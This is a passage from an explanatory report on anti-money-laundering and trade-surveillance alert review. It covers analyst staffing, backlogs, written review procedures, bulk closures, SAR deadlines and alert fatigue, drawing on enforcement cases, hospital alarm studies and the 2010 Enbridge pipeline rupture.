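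FinCEN also found that Shinhan's failure to hire enough analysts led to high turnover. Turnover can worsen a shortage because each departure leaves the remaining analysts with more work and more new staff to train. According to FinCEN, the bank had known of its deficiencies as early as 2015. Three regulators imposed penalties totalling $25 million in September 2023, and Shinhan admitted the facts in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023).

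At TradeStation Securities, the shortage of time may have led to superficial reviews instead of a backlog. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $700k fine on TradeStation Securities* reports that the firm's surveillance system produced about 100 alerts each trading day from 2016 to 2019. Two or three analysts, who also had other duties, were mainly responsible for reviewing them. If each analyst had six hours a day for alerts, as in the example, they could have spent 7 to 11 minutes on each one, but their other duties would have left less time. The analysts often closed alerts with no further action, did not always record why, and did not always refer suspicious trading to the anti-money-laundering department.

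Giving analysts more time did not fix these problems on its own. A new system installed in September 2019 roughly halved alerts, and the firm added three analysts in 2020, but FINRA found that the deficiencies continued until March 2022, when the firm finished changing how it documented referrals. Too little time may have contributed to the poor reviews, but the firm also had no reasonable system for supervising how analysts handled alerts.

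The workload at CommunityBank of Texas was apparently heavier still. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy, reports that the bank's analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day. This appears to be the figure for each analyst, in which case six hours of reviewing would leave less than four minutes per alert. The officer in charge also lacked sufficient justification for reducing the number of alerts reviewed. The bank admitted the facts in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2021) and paid $8 million.

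### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how several changes would affect the bank with 40 analysts and 20,780 alerts a month. One change is a better rule that still catches 80% of suspicious transactions but flags only 1% of harmless ones.

| Change | Alerts per month | Analysts needed to review all alerts | True cases found per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with review in random order | 20,780 | 58 | 554 |
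| Review by risk score | 20,780 | 58 | 716 |
| Higher threshold | 5,595 | 16 | 600 |
| Better rule | 10,790 | 30 | 800 |
| 18 more analysts | 20,780 | 58 | 800 |

Hiring more analysts is the direct answer when tests below the alert threshold keep finding serious cases or when the backlog keeps growing. New analysts take time to train, so the firm has to recruit them before it needs them. It also has to keep them. US Bank paid its investigators less than the market rate, and competitors hired them away. The bank left some of these salaries unchanged after its human resources and compliance staff complained.

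Temporary contractors are suited to clearing a backlog once. After a year, the example bank would have 76,560 waiting alerts, which would take about 213 months of analyst time to clear. The bank would also need 18 more permanent analysts, or fewer alerts, to stop the backlog from growing back.

Coinbase hired more than a thousand contractors and told its regulator in April 2022 that it had resolved the backlog. But its own checks in March had already revealed serious problems with some of the work. An audit firm then sampled the roughly 73,000 alerts that three of the contractors had cleared, and more than half of the sample failed the quality check. In a sample of 186 alerts of one type from one contractor, 96% failed. Another contractor's failure rate for one type of alert was 73%. NYDFS reports that Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 of the 73,000 alerts again.

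A reviewer can make the right decision and document it badly, so a failed check does not prove that a contractor missed a crime. Still, Coinbase had to pay for much of the work twice, and suspicious customers had more time to use the platform. NYDFS found that the training did not suit such a large workforce and that Coinbase did not properly track who attended it. At first, Coinbase also had no way to audit the contractors' own quality checks. It could have found the errors much sooner by checking a sample of each contractor's first few hundred alerts before assigning any more.

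USAA Federal Savings Bank had a similar problem. Compliance Week reports that FinCEN found the bank had failed to train its contractors properly or ensure that they were qualified.

Reviewing the oldest alerts first is simple and treats all alerts equally, but if the team can't keep up, every review eventually runs late, including those of the most serious cases. Reviewing by risk score finds the important cases sooner but leaves the lowest-scoring alerts unopened indefinitely, and some of those may have been scored wrongly. A sensible compromise is to review most alerts by score and set aside some time each month for a random sample of the rest. The sample shows what the firm is leaving unread, much as below-threshold testing shows what the threshold excludes. Neither order gives the team enough time to review every alert, and a firm that leaves low-scoring alerts unopened still has to explain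 why.

Slower customer growth gives a review team more time before alerts exceed its capacity. If alerts grow by a constant percentage each year and the team stays the same size, it falls behind after ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years, where s is the team's capacity divided by its current workload and g is the annual growth rate. With 70 analysts and alerts growing by 30% a year, the example bank would fall behind in about nine months. Halving the growth rate would extend that to about 17 months. Naito calculates that at 30% growth, doubling capacity postpones the problem by 2.6 years.

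At a modest growth rate, 2.6 years may be long enough to improve the rules or hire more people, but hiring alone was unlikely to work at Coinbase's rate. Naito's paper mainly concerns institutions that can't control how much the public submits to them, but a bank can limit how many customers it accepts. For example, it could pause new accounts in a product line whenever alerts wait longer than 30 days. Such a pause is costly for the business, so it gives managers outside compliance a reason to care about the backlog.

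**Better rules.** A rule that produces fewer false positives without missing more cases is the best outcome in the table, because it reduces the work and finds all 800 cases. It is hard to know whether a new system has achieved this. TradeStation's new system halved the number of alerts, but Shinhan's missed 468 cases in which the old system's alerts had led to SARs. USAA's new system had the opposite fault, and Compliance Week quotes FinCEN as calling it "too sensitive". A firm therefore can't treat a fall in alerts as evidence of a better rule until it has compared the new system's alerts with the old one's.

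### Whether penalties encourage too many alerts

A common complaint is that fines for missed activity push firms to raise too many alerts. There is some logic to this, because a missed case can lead to a fine, while a false positive only takes time to review. FinCEN's $185 million penalty against US Bank works out at about $87,000 for each late SAR. This figure is crude, because FinCEN fined the bank for running a deficient programme and the late SARs came from only part of the period. But a bank that expected to pay anything close to that for a missed case would have good reason to spend 25 hours reviewing alerts to find one.

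None of the firms described here paid a penalty just because a well-tested threshold missed something. US Bank hid its caps and stopped its tests, and Block had no analysis to support its thresholds. Raising more alerts did not protect firms that failed to review them, such as Coinbase, which left 100,000 unreviewed. FinCEN treated USAA's "unmanageable number of alerts and cases" as a fault in itself. These cases give firms a reason to raise only as many alerts as they can review, and to hire more reviewers if that leaves too much unexamined.

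The pressure may be stronger when an analyst decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). An unnecessary report usually costs the bank less than a missed one, so the analyst has a reason to report doubtful cases. Enforcement cases can't show how common this is, because they mostly concern firms that did too little. Measuring it would require evidence from banks that regulators have not penalized, such as changes in their thresholds and filings after a competitor was fined.

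US authorities have moved towards giving banks more discretion. According to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 would limit some enforcement to the most serious deficiencies and "does not contemplate regulatory second-guessing" of reasonable decisions about allocating resources. Banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action. A bank that raised its threshold after careful testing would have a stronger defence under this proposal, but US Bank's caps would be hard to defend as reasonable, given what its own tests showed.

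A 2025 presidential order directed banking regulators to identify and penalize banks that restrict customers' access to services because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The order gives banks a reason to be careful about closing accounts because of weak alerts, though it does not limit the number of alerts they can raise.

Regulators have continued to penalize firms that spend too little on monitoring. In March 2026, FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million, its largest penalty against a broker under the Bank Secrecy Act. Gibson Dunn reports that FinCEN considered the firm's programme under-resourced for the risks of its business. States can also act on their own. New York penalized Coinbase and Block under its own regulations, so it could penalize a firm licensed there for a backlog that federal regulators chose not to pursue.

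## Writing the review procedure and closing alerts

Analysts with enough time can still review alerts badly if nobody has told them what to check, what justifies closing an alert, or when to pass one on. A written review procedure gives them these instructions before the alerts arrive. US brokers must have one as part of their written supervisory procedures, but some firms' procedures have been too vague to follow.

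### Velocity Clearing's two surveillance systems

Velocity Clearing is a New Jersey broker with about 120 registered staff. Its surveillance software included a module for detecting prearranged trading, in which the buyer and seller agree on a trade in advance, often to make a security look more active than it is. The module stayed off from December 2019 until December 2022, although other brokers had asked Velocity about possible prearranged trading by more than 40 of its customers. After Velocity switched it on, the module produced more than 10,000 alerts by February 2023. Nicholson reports in *FINRA Fines Velocity Clearing $1 Million for Lapses in Manipulative-Trading Surveillance* that the firm never reviewed these alerts.

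Between December 2019 and June 2023, the software also raised nearly 150,000 alerts about spoofing, layering, wash trades and similar practices. (Nicholson's wording suggests this total may include the 10,000.) *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*, a summary of the case by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Velocity closed more than 147,000 of them, or 98%, without investigating them. It closed about a third on the day they appeared. Staff sometimes closed hundreds or thousands in a single day, and no supervisor checked the closures afterwards.

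For part of this period, one employee with other duties reviewed all the alerts. Velocity later hired five more compliance staff but gave them no training or written guidance on reviewing alerts. In July 2023 it replaced the software, and by early 2025 the new system had produced about 15.2 million alerts. According to MIAX Pearl's *Letter of Consent No. 2020066741308* (2025), a parallel settlement with one of the exchanges, over 5.2 million of these remained unreviewed, and the firm closed nearly all (presumably of the other 10 million) without any investigation.

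In September 2025 Velocity agreed to pay $1 million, split between FINRA and 12 exchanges, without admitting or denying the findings. It must hire an independent consultant, who will review its procedures and training and return within a year to check the changes. Morrison Foerster writes that FINRA viewed Velocity as a recidivist, but the settlement letter records no relevant disciplinary history.

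### How much time Velocity's reviewers had

The table estimates how long Velocity's staff could have spent on each alert. These figures are calculations, not FINRA findings. They assume about 900 trading days under the old software and 400 under the new, a steady flow of alerts, and six hours of review per person per day.

| Software | Alerts per trading day | People reviewing | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
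| Old | 167 | 1 | 130 seconds |
| Old | 167 | 6 | 780 seconds (13 minutes) |
| New | 38,000 | 6 | 3.4 seconds |
| New | 38,000 | 120 (all registered staff) | 68 seconds |

One reviewer, with 130 seconds per alert and less after other duties, was clearly too few. Six reviewers would have had 13 minutes per alert, more than TradeStation's analysts, who had at most 7 to 11. The extra staff should therefore have made some real reviews possible, at least until the prearranged-trading module roughly doubled the number of alerts. But FINRA found that reviews remained unreasonable after the hiring.

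One reason is that the new staff had no instructions for assessing alerts. Velocity's procedures required the firm to monitor customers for fraud, but did not list any factors to consider when assessing an alert or a customer's explanation for it. They also did not address whether a customer's total number of alerts mattered, how to record a decision, or when to ask a principal for a second review. Without this guidance, giving an analyst 13 minutes instead of two may not improve the review.

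The case shows that hiring people without instructing them did not fix the reviews. It doesn't prove that the missing procedure did more harm than the shortage of staff, because FINRA considered the larger team too small as well, and it is unclear how long all six worked with the old software or how much time they spent on alerts.

With the new software, Velocity could not fix the shortage by hiring. At 20 minutes per alert, 38,000 alerts a day would need more than 2,100 reviewers, about 18 times Velocity's registered staff. A written procedure could not have helped either, because reviewers had only 3.4 seconds per alert, barely enough to read its title. Velocity first had to reduce the alerts to a number its reviewers could handle, and then tell the reviewers what to do with them.

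### Procedures that reviewers could not apply

SpeedRoute, a broker that gives its clients access to the markets, wrote better procedures but did not add enough staff. According to FX News Group's *FINRA fines SpeedRoute for alleged rule violations*, SpeedRoute's procedures did not mention its surveillance software until October 2019. The version adopted that month still gave reviewers no steps to follow or factors to consider. The employee who reviewed alerts from August 2019 to June 2021 had never done this work and received no training.

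With no instructions to follow, SpeedRoute's reviewers closed spoofing and layering alerts without further investigation if the security had recently been in the news. FINRA pointed out that news about a security is irrelevant to whether someone is spoofing it. The firm also often accepted vague or repetitive explanations from clients without checking them.

SpeedRoute added the review and escalation steps to its procedures in December 2020, but FINRA found that its investigations remained poor until at least August 2021 and that it lacked sufficient resources until December 2023. Except for three months in 2021, one employee with other duties had thousands of alerts to review each month and often fell weeks or months behind. The firm paid a $300,000 fine.

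SageTrader, another broker, used undefined terms in its escalation rules. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Sagetrader for failure to reasonably supervise for potentially manipulative trading* reports that the firm's procedures required reviewers to send "significant" alerts to a committee without defining the term. Later versions required them to seek customers' explanations for alerts "of concern" and allowed them to close alerts that did not appear "egregious", but did not define those terms either. From June 2018, one person did all the first-level reviews. At the 2018 rate of more than 500,000 alerts a year, that person had about 11 seconds for each alert, by the same calculation as for Velocity.

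SageTrader relied on an unwritten "three-strike" rule. Oladipupo (2023), in *FINRA Hits SageTrader with New $100k Fine for AML Failure*, reports that a trader received a warning, then a one-day suspension, and finally lost access to the platform. FINRA's *BrokerCheck Report SAGETRADER, LLC* adds that the firm generally considered filing a SAR only after at least three valid alerts about one trader. The compliance officer who decided which alerts were valid had no experience or training in anti-money-laundering supervision, and no guidance on when to file a SAR.

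The rule was simple to apply, but it didn't match a broker's duty to report, which depends on whether the broker has reason to suspect a crime. One alert can be enough for that. SageTrader switched to a "one-strike" rule in June 2018, which removed traders sooner, but the firm still did not consider filing SARs. Cutting off a trader protects the broker, but without a report the authorities may not learn about the trading, and the trader can try another broker. SageTrader paid $100,000 over these failures in 2023, a year after it was fined $775,000 for its trading supervision.

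### Forwarding alerts without following up

Regal Securities had a manageable number of alerts, but the people reviewing them had a reason not to find problems. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Regal Securities for deficiencies in surveilling for potentially manipulative trading* describes how a branch manager sought the business of a former customer in July 2017. The compliance department initially recommended against opening the account because of the customer's past trading and margin calls (demands for more money to cover his borrowing), and the trading desk also raised a concern. Regal opened it anyway and made the branch manager and another representative on the account responsible for supervising it.

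The customer's second day of trading produced an alert for marking the close, which means trading just before the market closes to influence the closing price. Within about a week of the customer's first trade, a Regal executive warned that the firm might have to close the account. The account stayed open until January 2019 and produced about 1,600 alerts for marking the close and 40 for possible wash trading. Regal stopped the trading because the customer had failed to meet margin calls, not because of the alerts.

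Regal forwarded fewer than five alerts per trading day to two representatives, both licensed as principals. Its procedures did not describe how to review an alert or document the review, and the firm had evidence of a review in only a few instances. Neither representative raised a concern with compliance, and compliance did not ask what they had found. Regal paid a $50,000 fine.

Better instructions might not have been enough, because the branch manager had wanted this customer. Someone with no stake in the account needed to receive the alerts, or at least check the decisions.

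### What a usable procedure contains

A usable procedure answers seven questions for each type of alert. The specific deadlines and tests below are suggestions, not legal requirements.

1. **Who reviews it?** The procedure should name an owner and a deputy, neither of whom earns money from the account. At Osaic Institutions, staff were confused about who was responsible for reviewing exception reports. InvestmentNews' *FINRA fines Osaic Institutions $650k over AML lapses* reports that the firm never checked some of them and reviewed others up to 24 weeks late, although its policy required a review at least weekly.

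2. **How soon?** The deadline should depend on what could happen during the wait. A reviewer might have until the end of the day if the activity is continuing and the firm could stop it, and a week for other alerts. A missed deadline should automatically notify the owner's manager.

3. **Which facts?** For a suspected wash trade, the reviewer should find out who controls each account, who entered the orders, and how closely they match in time, price and size. The reviewer should also look for earlier trades between the same parties, including traders at different clients, which SpeedRoute did not track. Alerts about other traders at the same customer matter too. Four customers, each with hundreds of day traders, produced more than 70% of SageTrader's alerts, but the firm had no system for considering a customer's total.

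4. **What justifies closing?** The reviewer needs a fact that makes the suspected violation unlikely. If the reason would be equally true of a guilty customer, it is not good enough. A customer's explanation counts only after the reviewer has checked it against something else, such as account documents or later trades.

5. **When must a second person look?** Requiring two people for every alert would nearly double the work. A second review is most useful for severe alerts, repeated alerts about the same customer, bulk closures, and decisions by new reviewers. SageTrader's first-level reviewers could close alerts about possible manipulation without a principal's oversight, even though the main reviewer lacked experience when the firm hired him.

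6. **Whom to tell?** The procedure should replace words like "significant" with conditions that two reviewers would apply in the same way, such as "one person controls both accounts". It should also name the person who receives the alert and require that person to confirm receipt and return a decision.

7. **What to record?** The record needs enough detail for another reviewer to understand the decision without repeating the work.

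The procedure should also list the possible outcomes. FX News Group reports that TradeStation's analysts could close an alert, warn the customer, restrict trading in a security, close the account or refer the activity to the anti-money-laundering department. The procedure needs to make that referral a separate decision, because a firm can deal with a customer and still forget to consider a SAR, as SageTrader did.

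Detailed instructions can lead a reviewer to complete the checklist and stop thinking, and a manipulator who learns the conditions can avoid them. SageTrader told clients some of the settings its surveillance system used to generate alerts. The procedure should therefore set minimum checks and let reviewers escalate any alert that still looks wrong after them.

### A sample entry for a suspected wash trade

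In this invented example, the software has flagged a trade between two accounts at the same broker.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Wash-trade rule, 9 June 2026, 16:20 |
| Activity | Account A sold 5,000 shares to account B at $4.10 ($20,500 in total). |
| Control of accounts | Daniel Reed owns A. B belongs to a company whose only director is Reed, according to its account-opening form. |
| Orders | Same login, four seconds apart, same price and size |
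| Effect on market | 5,000 of the 13,200 shares traded that day |
| Earlier alerts | Two about account B since April. The reviewer closed both without checking who controlled the other account. |
| Explanation | Reed said he was moving the shares to his company. The company sold them back to him at $4.10 the next morning. |
| Decision and reason | Escalate. Reed controlled both sides, and the return sale contradicts his explanation. |
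| Reviewers | J. Ortiz, 10 June, 11:00. M. Chen agreed, 11:30. |
| Action | Chen blocked both accounts from trading this stock at 11:40. |
| Person told | The anti-money-laundering officer confirmed receipt at 11:55. |
| Next deadlines | SAR decision by 1 July. Filing by 9 July, counted from the alert. |

The broker's own records contain most of these facts. The ownership check matters most here, and two previous alerts led to no further action because the earlier reviewer didn't make it. The entry also separates the block on trading from the decision about a SAR, so that neither can substitute for the other.

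A closing entry can be much shorter, for example: "The accounts belong to unrelated customers with different representatives. They entered their orders three hours apart, and two million shares traded that day. I found no earlier trades between them and closed the alert." This takes about a minute to write, and another person can check every statement in it.

By contrast, an analyst at the broker Hilltop dismissed one firm's trading with the comment "activity appears normal", which contained no fact that a colleague could have checked against the accounts. A commentary on JD Supra lists what the analyst missed, including four accounts that made up over 78% of that firm's trading volume in low-priced securities and had traded the securities of 930 issuers.

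Standard phrases cause the same problem at a larger scale. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Unauthorized and Unsuitable Leveraged Trading* describes a broker that ignored nearly 10,000 alerts about one representative's accounts, often closing them with boilerplate notes that had no details about the customer. More than 2,500 of these alerts concerned portfolios with too much money in too few investments. A template can save time if it has blanks for the facts and leaves the conclusion to the reviewer.

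### When bulk closing is legitimate

Bulk closing means closing many alerts with a single decision. It is legitimate when one fact explains every alert in the group and someone has verified that fact for each of them.

Suppose a data feed sends a day's trades twice, and the surveillance software wrongly flags the copies as wash trades. It raises 4,000 alerts. Reviewing them individually, at 20 minutes each, would take about 1,333 hours. An analyst can instead match the trade identification numbers, which might show that 3,940 alerts involve copies and 60 do not. The analyst then closes the 3,940 together and reviews the 60 individually.

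A random sample would be a poor substitute for checking all the numbers by computer, which takes seconds. Even if 300 sampled alerts all turned out to be copies, as many as 1% of the group, or 40 alerts, could plausibly be something else. Sampling is more useful for finding other problems in the group, such as customers who appear in it unusually often.

The record of a bulk closure should state the condition that defined the group, list every alert that met it, and include the evidence for the condition and the name of a second person who approved the closure. The firm should be able to reopen the whole group if the explanation turns out to be wrong. It also needs to fix the cause, since a rule that produces thousands of identical false alerts every month will make bulk closing a habit.

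In a log, a legitimate bulk closure can look much like Velocity's, with thousands of alerts closed at once. Speed alone doesn't distinguish them, so an inspector has to see whether the firm can produce the fact the alerts shared and the check behind the closure.

An alert does not become less suspicious with age, so a firm with a large backlog should not close alerts just because they are more than six months old. US Bank's later reviews of old activity led to more than 2,000 SARs. If a firm decides that it can't review some old alerts, it should mark them "unreviewed" and have a senior manager sign the decision. Marking them "closed" removes the backlog from the dashboard and suggests that someone examined them.

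Skipping alerts by rule can have the same effect as bulk closing. From December 2019, SpeedRoute reviewed alerts only if a client triggered at least three on one security in a day, or six in a week. It applied this rule to layering alerts until August 2021 and to spoofing alerts until March 2022. A client could avoid review by spreading manipulation across several securities. Until October 2020, the software also ignored possible layering with fewer than seven orders, so layering had to meet two thresholds before anyone reviewed it.

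### Deadlines for suspicious activity reports

The usual 30-day limit for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) runs from the day an institution first detects facts that may justify one. If it has not identified a suspect by that day, it can take another 30 days to do so, but it must file within 60 days of detection. FinCEN (2025) restated these limits in FAQs issued jointly with four banking regulators on October 9, 2025.

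An alert by itself is often too weak to count as such facts, so a firm could argue that the 30 days begin only when an analyst understands what the alert means. This argument is risky for a firm that leaves alerts unopened, because it would let the firm postpone its deadline by not reviewing them. Counting the 30 days from the date of the alert avoids the dispute.

The deadlines for each stage must then add up to less than 30 days. A firm could allow 7 days for the first review, 15 for the investigation and decision, and 5 for preparing and filing the report, which leaves 3 days for delays. A procedure that gives analysts 60 days for the first stage, as Block's did, leaves no time for the later stages even under the longer limit.

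The review procedure also needs the correct dollar threshold for reporting. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Sanctions Firm for Applying Wrong SAR Threshold* explains that brokers must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more under certain circumstances, while a $25,000 threshold applies to national banks in some cases without an identified suspect. One broker used the banks' threshold for three years and failed to file 42 SARs. Analysts who followed that firm's procedure correctly would still have made the wrong decision, so a firm needs to check its procedure against the law before training analysts to use it.

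FinCEN also clarified in its answers that cash transactions near $10,000, the amount above which banks must report them, do not require a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rules. It said that after filing a SAR, an institution does not have to conduct a separate review to see whether the activity has continued, as long as its normal monitoring is reasonably designed to catch it. Many institutions had treated such reviews as mandatory because of a suggestion from 2000 to report continuing activity at least every 90 days.

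Institutions may follow the 90-day schedule or report new suspicious activity under the ordinary deadlines. Under the 90-day schedule, they file the first report by day 30 and a second report, covering the next 90 days, by day 150.

### Whether to record a decision not to file

FinCEN also stated that institutions do not have to document a decision not to file a SAR. It had previously encouraged this but never required it. If an institution chooses to keep a record, FinCEN said a short statement will probably suffice in most cases, with more detail for complex investigations. In its announcement, FinCEN said it wanted to stop institutions from spending resources on work that does not help law enforcement.

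The answer covers the Bank Secrecy Act, and FinCEN stated that the answer did not change any existing requirement. Willkie's *FINRA publishes AML advisory regarding SAR-related FAQs issued by FinCEN* (2025) reports that FINRA told firms about the guidance. But a broker's duty to supervise trading is separate, and FINRA's supervision rule still requires written records of transaction reviews. Nine days before FinCEN published its answers, the Velocity settlement included criticism of procedures that did not explain how to document an alert's disposition. Firms under the EU's market abuse rules must also keep a record of their reasons for not reporting suspicious trades.

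Writing shorter explanations can save a lot of time. Suppose the example bank from the previous section reviews all 19,980 of its monthly false positives and spends five minutes writing an explanation for each. The writing takes 1,665 hours a month, or the work of about 14 analysts. One-minute notes would take 333 hours and free about 11 of those analysts. Writing nothing would free only about three more.

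Without a note explaining why an alert was closed, a supervisor who wants to check the decision has to repeat the 20-minute review, and even then can't tell whether the first analyst examined the alert or just clicked "close". The next analyst to see the same customer won't know which explanations a colleague has already checked. An honest analyst also loses evidence that the decision was reasonable if the customer later turns out to be a criminal.

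There is a reasonable case for shorter explanations, because long ones take time away from investigations, and analysts who must write them for obvious false positives are likely to start copying old ones, which are less useful than one specific sentence. For most alerts, firms can best use FinCEN's guidance by replacing the long explanation with a note of one to three sentences that gives the decisive fact and where the analyst found it. They can keep the longer record for cases in which an investigator had real grounds for suspicion and decided not to file.

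## Keeping people from dismissing repeated alerts

An analyst with enough time and a clear procedure may still dismiss an alert because the last fifty like it were harmless. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts after many false or repeated ones. The best measurements of it come from hospitals, and the most detailed accounts of its consequences come from investigations of industrial accidents.

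### Why competent people stop responding

People learn how often a kind of alert proves true and respond about that often, which psychologists call probability matching. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alerts are real, so a reviewer examines one in ten. If the reviewer can't tell which alerts are real before examining them, the reviewer will find about 10 real cases and miss about 90.

Repeated alerts are also less informative. A doctor may know that two drugs can interact and prescribe both because the patient has taken them safely for years. The same warning at the next renewal adds no information, and dismissing it unread saves time. The risk is that the doctor will keep dismissing it after the patient's health has changed.

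Watching for rare events also wears down attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in even steps and to report an occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. An analyst whose queue is almost all false positives has a similar task, though it involves more reading.

Even when people examine an alert, they first think of the explanation that was right last time. If a broker's wash-trade alerts usually come from a duplicated data feed, an analyst may assume the feed is at fault again and look only for evidence of that.

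Some of this discounting is reasonable, because checking takes time. A check is worthwhile when pL is greater than c, where p is the chance that the alert is real, L is the loss the check would prevent and c is the cost of the check. If p is 1% and the check costs $10, the preventable loss must be more than $1,000. An analyst can then sensibly skip a possible $200 billing error, unless the law requires the check, but it would be a mistake to skip a possible $50,000 fraud out of the same habit. It is also a mistake to assume the usual value of p when an alert comes with evidence that the earlier ones lacked. A high dismissal rate is not enough to show that people are dismissing alerts wrongly, since a doctor who overrides 95% of warnings could be right every time.

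### What hospitals have measured

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

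Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recorded heart traces, blood pressure and medical records, and judged 88.8% of them false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false-alarm rates of 86% to 99.5% from other hospital studies. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an older count from a children's intensive care unit, where only 119 of 2,176 alarms led to a change in treatment.

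The average hides large differences between kinds of alarm. In San Francisco, 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that can kill within minutes, were false, compared with 87% for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that is often brief. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, only 12 ventricular tachycardia alarms, about one in 300, marked an episode of 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening.

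Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not nurses' responses, so their figures show why nurses might stop responding but not how often this happens. They also describe a death in 2010 that followed several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York City responded to alerts. The study covered 1.27 million clinical reminders (for example, that a patient is due for a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and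 a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received them about the same patient that year.

Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

If the extra reminders caused this drop, adding more can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. A clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, acceptance falls to 14% and the average to 0.56, and with five the average falls to 0.49. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit, about where this decline begins. The study's 95% confidence interval for the drop is 18% to 40%, which would put the start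 of the decline anywhere from two reminders to five. The study also compared clinicians with one another instead of adding reminders at random, so differences between their patients may explain part of the effect.

Clinicians did not seem to tire of reminders as the novelty wore off. The researchers followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and an earlier study found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

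A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. According to Ancker and colleagues, that review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. This seems to contradict their own result, but override rates count appropriate overrides along with inappropriate ones. A smaller study they cite is more informative because experts read patients' charts to judge which overrides of drug interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

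Recent reviews support the general picture, but their evidence isn't much stronger. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms after earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in UK hospitals that compared nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift with those who received fewer than 10. The first group overrode more alerts and reported a greater loss of vigilance, but the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and can't show what caused the difference.

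Interviews suggest that the timing of alerts matters as well as their volume. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant objected to reminders that appear when a clinician opens a patient's chart, because the clinician has usually opened it for another reason. A hospital could keep such a reminder but show it when the clinician makes the relevant decision.

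### How Enbridge's controllers explained away a rupture

At 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once in the company's control room in Edmonton, Canada. A severe leak alarm followed within about five minutes, from software that compared the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) gives the fullest account of what followed. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates US transport accidents.)

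The analyst responsible for the leak software blamed the alarm on column separation, a pocket of vapour in the pipe that can trigger a leak alarm when nothing is leaking. Controllers often saw it when they started or stopped a line. The alarm cleared by itself once the oil stopped flowing, and the operators were no longer concerned.

The next shift restarted the line at about 4 a.m., and a leak alarm appeared within eight minutes. Enbridge's rules required controllers to shut down a line if they could not resolve column separation within 10 minutes. A shift lead and another analyst told the operator to continue, and a colleague pointed to a draft procedure that allowed more time. After almost an hour, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons had reached the far end. The operator told a colleague that the line either had drained during the shutdown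 or was leaking.

The controllers stopped pumping, discussed the problem with a supervisor, and restarted the line at 7:20 a.m. for another half hour. The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of all the oil released. The control room learned of the rupture at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after it happened, when a gas company worker reported oil on the ground.

Few of the controllers had ever experienced a rupture, and the NTSB considered it natural for them to assume column separation at first. But the evidence changed during the night. To use invented figures, suppose that only one leak alarm in 1,000 meant a rupture, and that the pressure fails to recover after an hour of pumping in every rupture but in only one column separation in 100. That failure would then raise the chance of a rupture to about 9%. The clean-up had cost more than $767 million by July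 2012, so even a small chance of pumping more oil out of a broken pipe outweighed the cost of leaving the line shut while someone checked.

Before the second restart, the analyst told the shift lead that the leak alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, since nobody had established that there was any column separation. Column separation usually occurs where the elevation changes, and the land around Marshall was relatively flat.

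Enbridge had adopted its 10-minute rule after making the same mistake in 1991. When a pipeline ruptured in Minnesota that year, controllers also blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour, according to the NTSB, as quoted in The Tyee (2012), a Canadian news outlet. The Tyee reports that a regional manager who knew this history approved a third restart in 2010, but it never took place.

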